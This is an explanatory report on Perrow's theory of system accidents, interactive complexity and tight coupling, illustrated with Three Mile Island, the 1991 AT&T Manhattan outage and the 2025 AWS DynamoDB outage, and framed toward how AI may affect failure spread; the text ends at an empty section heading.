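# Complexity and tight coupling: how AI changes the way failures spread in health care, construction and education

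## Three Mile Island and the idea of a system accident

A system accident, or normal accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the system's parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden from the people running it. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others because the system allows little time, slack or choice of method.

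Perrow began with reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and ships, and later added hospitals and financial markets. Other writers have since applied the theory to artificial intelligence (AI), and some claim that AI pushes whole sectors, such as health care, construction and education, towards tight coupling. Both of Perrow's terms are easiest to understand from the accident that prompted them.

### The morning of 28 March 1979

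A reactor of the Three Mile Island type has two loops of water. The first runs through the core under high pressure and carries heat away. That heat passes to the second loop in the steam generators, where the second loop's water (the feedwater) boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank on the first loop, the pressurizer, normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. The steam keeps the pressure steady and absorbs shocks.

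At 36 seconds past four in the morning, with Unit 2 running at 97 per cent of full power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The probable trigger was water that had leaked into the compressed-air lines that worked the valves of a water purifier, as had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Heat now had no way out of the first loop, so its water expanded, the pressure climbed, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to relieve it. Eight seconds in, the control rods dropped and stopped the nuclear reaction. These responses were all normal. Radioactive decay still produced heat, about 6 per cent of the earlier output, which was enough to wreck the core if nothing cooled it.

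Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and an operator noticed that they were running. But a valve was closed on each of the emergency lines, so the pumps were delivering no water, and he did not notice the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light; nobody knows why he missed the other. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test and most likely never reopened them. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found the closed valves and opened them. Investigators judged that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, except that it took attention the crew needed elsewhere.

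The relief valve, which mattered far more, should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open. The operators thought it was shut because of a light on the control panel. As Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the plant's owners had added this light after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it showed only whether a signal had been sent to open or close the valve, not the valve's actual position. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, escaped through it and through a drainage line that the operators had opened.

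Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure switched on a safeguard that was still working, a pair of high-pressure injection pumps that together sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first loop. If the operators had left the pumps running, the accident would have been only an inconvenience. About two and a half minutes later, they shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water around the core began to boil, and by 6:45 a.m. perhaps two-thirds of the core was above the water.

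By then, the operators had stopped the leak by closing a backup valve at 6:22. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow credits the idea to someone who had just arrived, though testimony conflicts about whose idea it was. More than half the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, this was the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, but the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

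### Why trained operators cut off the water

The plant had no instrument that showed how much water was in the core. According to the NRC's backgrounder, operators judged it from the water level in the pressurizer. This normally works, but during the accident the level rose while the reactor was losing water. At first it rose because the coolant expanded as it heated and the injection pumps were adding more. About five and a half minutes into the accident, steam bubbles formed in the core and pushed water from the core up into the pressurizer.

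The rising water level frightened the operators because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition called "going solid". A pressurizer full of water has no cushion of steam, so the pressure becomes hard to control and a shock in the pipework can break something. Cutting the injection of water was the standard way to prevent this. Here it was a mistake that reinforced itself, because less injected water meant more boiling, more boiling pushed the level higher, and the higher level seemed to confirm that the reactor had plenty of water.

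There were signs that the relief valve was open, but each had an innocent explanation. One emergency procedure gave 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as the sign that it was open. A slight leak had kept that pipe hot for weeks, and the shift supervisor remembered normal readings of about 198°F and a little over 200°F. He recalled a reading of about 230°F from that morning, which he attributed to leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but Perrow notes that the computer printout was running an hour or more late. Over 100 alarms went off within minutes. The plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived 45 minutes into the accident, later testified that he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure.

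The accident led to a public argument about who was at fault. The manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, blamed the operators. The commission appointed by President Carter mostly blamed them too, though it also found problems in design, training and procedures. The Essex Corporation, a consultancy working for the NRC, instead attributed the operators' errors to poor equipment design, poor presentation of information, and inadequate procedures and training.

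Perrow sided with the operators, and two of his facts are hard to dismiss. The first is that the same type of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew also cut back the injection pumps. The reactor escaped damage because it was at only 9 per cent power and the crew soon found the valve. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning stalled inside the company for well over a year, partly because some of its own experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely with water. So the operators at Three Mile Island did what some of the reactor's designers would have told them to do. The second fact is that after the accident Babcock and Wilcox sent out new instructions to keep the pumps running, another plant followed them some months later with dangerous results, and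 the instructions moved back towards the old ones. The right action depends on the kind of leak, and a crew has to act before it knows which kind it has.

Investigators pointed out that falling pressure with a steady coolant temperature is characteristic of a leak, and both readings were available, so a crew could have identified the problem. But the industry trained operators on one failure at a time because the possible combinations are nearly endless, and this crew had a few minutes to interpret a misleading light and a misleading rise on a gauge. It seems unfair to expect most crews to have done better.

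### Incidents, accidents and the two kinds of accident

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island: the loss of feedwater, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. Three of them had happened before, and he judged that the crew would have easily handled any one of them on its own. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work for a university course places all four within the first 13 seconds.

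To classify the event, Perrow divided any system into four levels. A part is the smallest piece that matters, such as a valve. A unit is a set of parts that do one job together, such as a steam generator. A subsystem combines several units, such as the generators, pumps and purifiers in the feedwater loop. The system is the whole plant. An incident is a failure that damages only parts or a single unit, even if the plant has to stop. An accident damages a subsystem or the whole system and interrupts its output, or threatens to. By these definitions, Davis-Besse had an incident and Three Mile Island had an accident, although the two events began in much the same way.

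Accidents divide into two types. In a component failure accident, one or more failures lead to harm along a path that the designers anticipated. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, rightly stresses that the only test is whether the designers anticipated the path to harm, not how many failures occurred or how much harm they did. Perrow did not count the explosion at Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. System accidents are much less common than component failure accidents. They are "normal" in the sense that the possibility is inherent in the system, just as death is normal for a person although it happens only once.

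Perrow's components include design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment, so failures can lie outside the machinery. A component can also contribute to an accident while working as designed, as the indicator light at Three Mile Island did. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make the general criticism that Perrow concentrated on failures, although parts that all work as designed can still combine to do harm.

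Peter Ladkin, who has studied computer-related aviation accidents, observes that the classification also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries of the subsystems, so the same event can be a component failure or an interaction failure. Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island, while the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed six. Writers also dispute how well the accident fits Perrow's theory, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) gives more weight to years of improvised workarounds at the plant.

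### Interactive complexity

In the 1981 article, Perrow wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the two terms meant the same thing. In the book he separates them, which makes the theory useful because a system can have one property without the other.

The book first classifies single interactions as linear or complex. A linear interaction is part of the planned sequence of work, or is at least visible and easily understood. If a crane's hook gives way above a boiler, the interaction is unplanned but still linear, because the crane operator knows at once what is about to happen. A complex interaction is unplanned or unfamiliar, and the people present either cannot see it or cannot immediately understand it. Even an interaction that the designers intended can be complex if people use it so rarely that they have forgotten about it. The great majority of interactions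 in every system, including nuclear plants, are linear. Perrow calls a system "complex" when it has more complex interactions than most systems do, so complexity is a matter of degree.

An accident on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows the same kind of interaction outside a reactor. Heading up the Mississippi near New Orleans, the ship grazed a submerged wreck. Some charts had the wreck in the wrong place, and all of them gave its depth for a time of year when the river was higher. The cut was small, but it was exactly where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked through the seal around a shaft into the engine room. In the greater heat there, it evaporated and formed an explosive gas, which could ignite because an engine room always has sparks.

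The crew had felt a small bump, but several minutes passed before they knew they had a fire. They then turned water hoses on it, which spread the oil and broke it into finer droplets that burned more easily. Hours later, a trained fire crew came aboard with the right equipment, opened a door and met a series of explosions. Three small, nearly empty gas cylinders had burst in the heat. Someone had sensibly put them just inside the door to await exchange. The fire crew concluded that the space behind the door was full of explosive gas, although that gas had gone by then, and gave up on that part of the ship.

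The oil tank and the engine room stood close together, though no one had designed a connection between them. Such closeness is the first source of complexity that Perrow lists. The table shows six of these sources beside their opposites in a linear system.

| Source of complexity | Opposite in a linear system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parts stand close together | Parts stand well apart | The oil tank beside the pump room on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* |
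| Common-mode connections: several parts rely on one | Each part has its own connection | One heat exchanger that serves two stages of a chemical process |
| Unfamiliar feedback | Few feedback loops | At Three Mile Island, less injected water raised the level that operators were trying to lower |
| Many interacting controls | Separate controls with one purpose each | Injection pumps that changed both the water in the core and the level in the pressurizer |
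| Indirect information | Direct readings | A light that showed the signal to the valve and not the valve's position |
| Poorly understood processes | Well-understood processes | A chemical reaction that responds to a control over only part of its range |

Perrow also lists interconnected subsystems and a shortage of substitutes as signs of complexity. He lists the shortage of substitutes as a sign of tight coupling too, so the two properties overlap somewhat.

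Common-mode failure, in which one failure disables several parts at once, often results from sensible attempts to save resources. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another. This saves fuel, but both stages then depend on the same heat exchanger. If it fails, one stage overheats while the other goes cold, and the operators see two problems in two places with no obvious link. A flood or heatwave can also disable several parts of any system at once.

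Spare components are the usual defence against failure, but they can make this problem worse. E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety* whom Perrow cites, concluded that common-mode failures result from adding complexity to a design, and complained that every proposed fix added still more components. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

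When a process transforms material out of sight, as in a chemical reactor or nuclear core, people often know that it works without knowing quite why. At one chemical plant in Perrow's book, the start-up procedure assumed that lowering the pressure of the fuel gas would directly change the temperature of the gas leaving the furnace. After a catastrophic failure, an engineer at the plant reported that this was true over only part of the range. An operator who watched the temperature and followed the procedure could easily have misjudged the pressure.

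Reliance on indirect information can be just as hard to remove. After Three Mile Island, a Babcock and Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core, saying that installing one would create other problems.

### Complexity without advanced technology

Perrow judges a system's complexity by how its parts interact, not by its size or the sophistication of its machinery, as people do in everyday speech. Making drugs or fighter aircraft is far from simple, but he treats both as linear because the steps follow a plan and people can see where a failure will lead. More advanced technology can even reduce interactive complexity. Perrow's example is the jet engine, which is more linear than the piston engine.

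A university has little advanced machinery and few stages of production, but Perrow still puts it among the complex systems because its people play several roles at once. If a chemistry lecturer resigns, for example, a laboratory course loses its teacher, a research grant its holder and a doctoral student a supervisor. If the student then leaves too, a first-year class that the student taught has no instructor, and whoever timetabled that class may never have heard of the grant. Nobody planned these links, and few people at the university could list them.

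But universities are loosely coupled, so they do not have accidents like a reactor meltdown. Another teacher can take over a course, or the students can take it next year, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Perrow adds that universities value unexpected interactions, which are a hazard in a reactor. So a high degree of interactive complexity is not in itself a defect or proof that a system is dangerous.

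### What counts as AI

The automatic controls at Three Mile Island followed fixed rules that engineers had written and involved no AI. Much of the evidence about how failures spread in other sectors also concerns ordinary software of this kind. In this report, "AI" means software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. Predictive models estimate a number or a category, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight. Generative models produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. Agents, which usually have a generative model at their centre, act through other software. They can send messages, change records or place orders, sometimes through many steps without a person approving each one.

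Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply Perrow's theory to systems with AI components. They argue that giving these components a broader role makes the whole system harder for its operators to understand, and so leads to more system accidents. They deduce this from the theory rather than from accident counts, so the claim is only as strong as the theory. It also leaves open what should count as a component. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating the large general-purpose model behind a chatbot or an agent as a single component, even if a diagram shows it as one box with very little around it to interact with, because the model contains a vast array of components, inputs and human decisions.

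## Tight coupling and how it makes failures grow

Interactive complexity explains why people may not understand a failure when it happens, and coupling affects how far the failure spreads before they do. *When Accidents Are Normal* reproduces a passage in which Perrow borrows the term from mechanics, where tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The parts of a loosely coupled system still respond to one another, but people can delay a step, change the order of the work or use a substitute. The organisational theorist Karl Weick described schools as loosely coupled in 1976, eight years before Perrow's book.

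### Six contrasts between tight and loose coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow lists six differences, which the table pairs with everyday examples.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait. Caramel burns if the cook leaves the stove to answer the door. | The process can wait. Laundry keeps until tomorrow. |
| Order of steps | The order is fixed. Dough has to rise before it goes into the oven. | The order can change. A shopper can go to the bank before or after the chemist. |
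| Number of methods | Only one method works. A single ferry serves an island. | Several methods work. People reach a town by road, rail or bicycle. |
| Slack | There is little spare time, staff or stock. A traveller has four minutes between trains. | There is plenty to spare. A traveller has an hour between trains. |
| Buffers | Only planned buffers exist. A diver has reserve air only if someone packed it. | People can find buffers on the spot. A cook ruins dinner and finds pasta in the cupboard. |
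| Substitutes | Substitutes are few, and someone must arrange them beforehand. A replacement pair of glasses needs the right prescription. | Substitutes are easy to find. A cook who has no leeks uses onions. |

Tightly and loosely coupled systems can both have buffers and substitutes, but in a tightly coupled system someone generally has to think of them in advance. When something fails, people have little time to improvise and few alternatives, though they sometimes manage it. At Three Mile Island, staff kept the coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core or to survive such intense radiation. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate without it.

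A loosely coupled system can still be poorly prepared for failures. Perrow observes that designers of such systems often count on people to improvise, and so leave out even obvious safety devices. If managers then cut the spare staff and stock that made improvisation possible, the system has no planned safeguards to replace them, and it can become dangerous even though no one has added a hazard.

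Coupling can also loosen over time. According to *Accidents, Normal*, air traffic control was more tightly coupled before rules on separation and narrow flight lanes put more distance between aircraft. But people keep building tightly coupled systems because they have advantages, and because slack looks wasteful while everything works. Perrow's article notes that tight coupling may be necessary for the cheapest operation and the fastest throughput, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* attributes it to the pursuit of functionality and efficiency. American power companies, for example, scaled up a compact naval reactor and got a far more efficient plant than the Canadian design, which is reportedly more forgiving.

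### Coupling, dependence and shared suppliers

A café that keeps three days' milk in the fridge and one that keeps three hours' milk both depend on their supplier, but the second is more tightly coupled to it. If a delivery fails to arrive, the first café has time to phone other suppliers, while the second stops serving coffee before lunch. How fast a failure spreads therefore depends on how long each organisation could last without its usual supply and what it could use instead, as well as on who relies on whom.

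Programmers use "coupling" in another sense. *Managing Coupling*, a chapter of the textbook *Modern Software Engineering*, defines it as "the degree of interdependence between software modules" and points out that modules with no coupling could not communicate. Programmers mostly worry about this kind of coupling because it makes code hard to change. A programmer would call two programs loosely coupled if they shared only one short message. But the pair is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense if the second program must act on that message within a tenth of a second and has no other source of information.

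Perrow's sense of coupling also applies to computing. Kuhn (1997) describes how the computer scientist John Rushby adapted it to refer to limits on timing, on the order of operations and on which inputs a system will accept. A control system with strict deadlines is tightly coupled, while the internet is loosely coupled because data can take many routes.

Shared dependency is the easiest of these ideas to confuse with tight coupling. A shared dependency is a supplier, model or piece of software that many otherwise separate organisations rely on. Suppose a hundred shops use the same card-payment company. When the company's system fails, all hundred lose their card sales at once. No shop has passed the failure to another, though it looks that way from outside. A barrier between the shops would therefore not help, but a second payment company or accepting cash would. In a cascade, by contrast,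 each failure causes further failures, and a barrier partway along can stop it.

The more organisations share a supplier, the more of them can fail at once, and those most tightly coupled to it suffer soonest. Perrow lists common-mode connections, his closest equivalent to shared dependencies, under complexity rather than coupling.

One event can involve both complexity and tight coupling. In January 1990, a fault spread through the long-distance network of the American telephone company AT&T. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a programming error led a switch to overwrite some of its own data. Error-correction software detected the damage and shut the switch down to reset it. Every switch ran the same software, so the resets cascaded through the network.

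The failure spread through the ordinary messages that AT&T's switches sent to their neighbours after recovering. A neighbour that received a second message while still processing the first would also reset. AT&T stabilised the network by reducing the number of messages, which gave the switches time to process each one. The switches shared a dependency because they all ran the same software, and they were tightly coupled because the messages came so close together. If either condition had been absent, the failure would probably have stayed small.

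### How a small failure grows

A tightly coupled system can turn a small failure into a large one in several ways. The simplest is that the failure spreads faster than people can diagnose it. The university *Book Review* of Perrow's work notes that speed should be judged against the time people need to think. A fault that takes an hour to do harm gives a crew enough time if they can understand it in ten minutes, but not a committee that meets once a week.

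Suppose a fault makes every bill an office sends out wrong. The number of wrong bills equals the processing rate multiplied by the time until someone detects the fault and stops the work. If the fault goes unnoticed for three hours, a clerk who prepares 20 bills an hour sends 60 wrong bills, while a program that sends 2,000 an hour sends 6,000. Someone would have to stop the program within 1.8 minutes to limit the damage to 60 bills. Faster processing therefore needs proportionally faster detection to keep the harm from one fault the same. The calculation assumes that every wrong bill does the same harm and that nobody can recall it. Speed matters less where people can easily correct a mistake afterwards. It matters a great deal in automated financial trading, where transactions are much faster and often hard to reverse.

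Failures also grow because buffers run out. A failure spreads past a buffer only if the broken part is down for longer than the buffer lasts. For example, a factory might wash bottles and then fill them, with two hours' worth of clean bottles stored between the two machines. If the washer breaks and is down for 90 minutes, the filling machine never stops. If it is down for three hours, filling stops for one hour. The time before anyone notices the failure counts too. If the staff overlook the broken washer for an hour and then take 90 minutes to repair it, filling stops for half an hour.

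The store also takes time to refill, so it may be empty if a second breakdown happens that afternoon. If the owner halves the store, the saved space is obvious immediately, but nothing else seems to change until a repair takes more than an hour, which may not happen for years.

A missing substitute can turn a brief interruption into a long one. In a tightly coupled system, the substitute must already exist, work, and not depend on whatever has just failed. Staff often cannot be sure of this until they need it. The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always run with some parts broken, and that they keep running because they have many spares and people work around the flaws. If Cook is right, people can lose a spare without noticing, as happened with the closed emergency valves at Three Mile Island. Cook's text is a short treatise without data, so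 it does not show how often this happens.

Sometimes a substitute works but cannot handle the extra load. Suppose that four pumps each run at 80 per cent of capacity and one stops. The other three would need to run at 107 per cent to do the same work. If another pump then fails or shuts down to prevent damage, the remaining two face an even greater load. If the four pumps had been running at 60 per cent, the loss of one would have raised the others only to 80 per cent. The connection that lets working parts take over from a failed one can therefore also spread the failure, depending on how much spare capacity they have.

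The telephone network shows how well such connections can work. Kuhn considers the American network loosely coupled because its switches reroute calls around a failed switch. In the two years from April 1992, it was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Kuhn counted 303 large outages in that period. Only 18 were overloads, but they accounted for 44 per cent of the downtime, measured as the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage. Kuhn counts any demand beyond what the network was built to carry as an overload, and the figures do not separate out cases where the extra load came from a failed part elsewhere.

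Finally, hurried intervention can make a failure worse, as it did when the crew of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* sprayed water on burning oil. In a tightly coupled system, people often have to act before they know what is wrong. According to the *Book Review*, operators then tend to make a tentative guess, act on it and see whether the first results fit. If they do, the operators forget that it was a guess and are baffled by later evidence against it, when they should treat that evidence as a clue. Cook adds that every action by an operator is a gamble, including the ones that work. People reviewing an accident judge the bad gambles harshly because they know the outcome.

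Automatic recovery carries a similar risk. Kuhn's records include 44 outages from software errors, and 31 of them arose while the software was in recovery mode. The recovery-mode outages lasted 87 minutes on average, compared with 188 minutes for those from errors in normal operation. Kuhn still judges that self-checking and recovery software made the network more dependable overall.

A third illustration shows how all these effects combine. Suppose that each failure causes *m* further failures on average, and that *m* is below 1. The first failure causes *m* others, these cause *m*² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

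1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

| Average number of further failures (*m*) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 50 |

When *m* rises from 0.9 to 0.98, an increase of 9 per cent, the expected total rises fivefold. A modest loss of slack can therefore do much more harm in a system where *m* is already close to 1 than in one with plenty of slack. If *m* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, and in practice the failures continue until no parts are left to affect or someone intervenes.

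The total also varies widely around its average. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the simplest random pattern, and *m* is 0.9, then about 41 per cent of initial failures cause no others, even though the average total is 10. So a long run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that a system is safe. In real systems, each failure may also use up slack and raise *m*, or operators may isolate the damaged part and lower it.

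### The New York telephone failure of 1991

On 17 September 1991, the electricity company Consolidated Edison asked AT&T to run its switching centre at 33 Thomas Street, in Lower Manhattan, on the building's own generators. It was a warm day and the public supply was under strain. AT&T had agreed to help at such times, and staff made the routine change at about 10 a.m.

Telephone equipment of this kind runs on direct current, which devices called rectifiers produce from the alternating current of the mains or a generator. According to the engineer Matt Horn (2026), in *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control*, a voltage spike at 10:10 tripped a protective relay that someone had set wrongly during recent modernisation work, and the rectifiers on the 20th floor shut off. Early reports differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, published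 the day after the failure, AT&T officials said that generators had failed to start because of a faulty rectifier. Horn's account is probably more reliable, since it is more detailed and draws on a synopsis that AT&T issued two weeks later. In both accounts, batteries took over automatically.

The batteries worked as AT&T intended. They were wired alongside the rectifiers, so the voltage dropped slightly and then stayed almost level, and every line kept working. For more than six hours, nothing in the telephone service itself showed that the batteries were draining.

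The alarms should have given that sign. Horn reports that an indicator bulb had burned out. On the 14th floor, another alarm circuit lacked a 25-inch metal strap, and nobody had checked that circuit for 15 months. It carried current only during a fault, so a broken circuit looked the same as a healthy power supply. A bell rang, but someone had clamped it so it was too quiet to hear. A warning light in the power room probably worked, but no one walked through in time to see it. *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, found that all the staff who normally monitored the alarms were away at a training session on a new alarm system.

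At about 4:30 p.m., workers tried to return the building to the public supply and discovered the fault. The batteries died before they could fix it, at about 4:40 by Horn's account. In the terms of the bottling example, the buffer lasted six and a half hours, but workers found the fault only about ten minutes before it ran out. Resetting a relay is probably quick, so an alarm at 10:10 would very likely have prevented the outage. The batteries gave AT&T plenty of time to act, but they also hid the fault by keeping everything looking normal. A buffer that does this needs an alarm to tell people when it is in use.

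The failure blocked about five million calls and shut down 80 per cent of the telephone circuits of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. Controllers at New York's radar centre and three main airports lost radar feeds, radio links and the automated system for handing over flights. They switched to short-range radios and relayed messages from tower to tower, while the FAA halted traffic at the airports. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a US General Accounting Office report for a congressional subcommittee, records 1,174 cancelled or delayed flights and 85,000 inconvenienced passengers. Full service took more than seven hours to return.

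The FAA had backup lines as well as primary ones, but Horn found that both ran through equipment powered from the same room, so one power failure could disable both. The GAO describes a wider trend that made such overlaps more serious. Fibre-optic cables and computerised switches could handle far more calls than older equipment, so companies sent their traffic through fewer channels and buildings, and the failure of any one channel or building affected more people.

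AT&T and the FCC disagreed about the cause. The Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future* reports that the company, in a letter to the FCC, blamed staff who had not followed its procedures and denied any inherent flaw in its systems. The FCC blamed the power equipment, the alarms and the management. The FCC's explanation is more convincing because nobody had checked a circuit for 15 months, so the neglect began long before the day of the outage.

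By Perrow's definitions, this was probably a component failure accident, despite the number of failures involved. AT&T had installed batteries and alarms in case the power failed, so its designers had anticipated this path to harm. Tight coupling can spread a failure widely even when the interactions are easy to understand. AI played no part in the electrical equipment failures or the human oversights.

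### The Amazon cloud outage of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. It groups its data centres into regions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) covers an outage in its Northern Virginia region that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. The outage started with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find the database through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which AWS updates automatically as machines fail or are added.

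A program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of machines, and three programs called Enactors, in separate locations, copied the latest list into the DNS. AWS used three so that the updates would continue if one failed. Each Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started applying the list.

That night, one Enactor was unusually delayed and fell far behind. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check was long out of date, then wrote its old list over the new one. The second Enactor deleted that list because it was so old, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another update, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

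The flaw had always been there, but it took unusual timing to expose it. AWS ran three Enactors to make the system more reliable, yet the accident could not have happened with only one, which makes it a good example of a complex interaction. AWS's account does not mention AI, and the programs it describes follow fixed rules.

Anything that needed a new connection to DynamoDB through that entry point failed immediately. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began. The disruption continued for almost 12 more hours, mainly because of backlogs and automatic responses.

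The first backlog was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes to keep the lease current. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When it came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and the program put them back in the queue. The queue kept the system from recovering even after the original fault was gone, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

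Engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management machines at 4:14 a.m., which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. But the delay had created a second backlog, of network settings, so until 10:36 many new virtual machines started without being able to communicate properly.

The missing settings then disrupted another automatic system. AWS runs health checks on the equipment that distributes traffic and removes anything that appears to have failed. The checks now included new machines whose settings had not arrived, so healthy equipment failed one check, passed the next and kept moving in and out of service. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic switch that removed still more capacity, leaving some customers' applications without enough. At 9:36 a.m.,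 engineers turned the switch off, and the connection errors stopped. As when the crew cut the water at Three Mile Island, a response that normally protects the system did harm because it was based on a misleading reading.

Automation therefore started the outage, could not repair it and later prolonged it, and engineers had to step in by hand at each stage. AWS regards automation as crucial for keeping its many records current and for handling hardware failures, work that people could hardly do by hand. The company does not say how many failures its automation prevents, so this one outage cannot show whether AWS would be safer without it. After the outage, AWS turned off the DNS automation for DynamoDB worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

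Customers fared better where the coupling was looser. Virtual machines that were already running kept running. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those, although the copies fell out of sync with the originals in Virginia. AWS's support centre also switched to another region as planned. It could bypass a program that supplied account information if that program failed to respond, but the program responded with invalid data, and the centre locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

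Outside AWS, the outage mostly affected services through a shared dependency. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours, as were Amazon's music and video streaming. These services all relied on the same AWS region, so they went down without Signal causing the streaming failures or the reverse.

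## Placing a system on the complexity and coupling chart

Perrow combined his two properties in a chart. Interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. The table shows some of his placements, which *Accidents, Normal* reprints.

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport, continuous processing of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
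| Loose coupling | The post office, assembly lines, trade schools, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies |

If part of a dam gives way, engineers can see what happened but may be unable to correct it or stop the damage from spreading. A post office also works in steps that its staff can follow, but a sack of letters can wait until morning. In a research firm, projects affect one another in unplanned ways, but a late experiment seldom ruins the rest. Nuclear plants are in the top right corner, where a crew may have to act before it understands the problem. Junior colleges and airways are near the centre, so a small change of judgement could move either into another quadrant.

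Universities, junior colleges and trade schools each have a separate place on the chart, so a label such as "education" or "health care" covers systems that may differ a good deal.

The chart shows how prone a system is to system accidents, not how much harm it could do. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) uses bakeries to illustrate the difference. Perrow attributed their safety to linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery with complex interactions would still be very unlikely to explode, because baking does not release much energy. Anyone using the chart has to say separately what harm they are worried about.

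### Perrow's placements as judgements

Complexity is a matter of degree, as Perrow warned in *Normal Accidents*, so each position on the chart is a judgement. He placed systems on it without measuring anything.

Perrow also admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that his reasoning might be circular. He might have placed some systems on the chart based on a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If air traffic control had few, he would have assumed that it "must" be fairly simple and loosely coupled, then looked for evidence of that. The chart could not then explain why air traffic control has few system accidents, because its position would already depend on that fact. He saw no way to rule this out for the systems he had used to develop the scheme, and proposed testing it on other systems with more rigorous concepts.

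Leveson and colleagues object more generally that Perrow gave each industry a single position, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. American nuclear plants resemble one another because the country historically mandated one basic design, and plants elsewhere need not share its properties. Leveson and colleagues also point out that refineries and chemical plants have many accidents although Perrow put manufacturing at the bottom left of the chart. This counterexample is weaker because he placed chemical plants separately, at the top right.

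Their remedy is to classify each system by its actual design, which makes particular sense for AI. The same program may affect coupling quite differently in a clinic that lets it book appointments than in one that lets it only suggest them.

The two axes may not be independent either. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Their conclusion depends partly on their definition, in which each part of a tightly coupled system has close links to many other parts. Perrow defines coupling by time, slack and choice of method, so a system such as a dam can be tightly coupled and still easy to understand. But removing slack can expose links that the slack had hidden, so a change that moves a system up the chart may also move it to the right.

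### Boundaries and time scales

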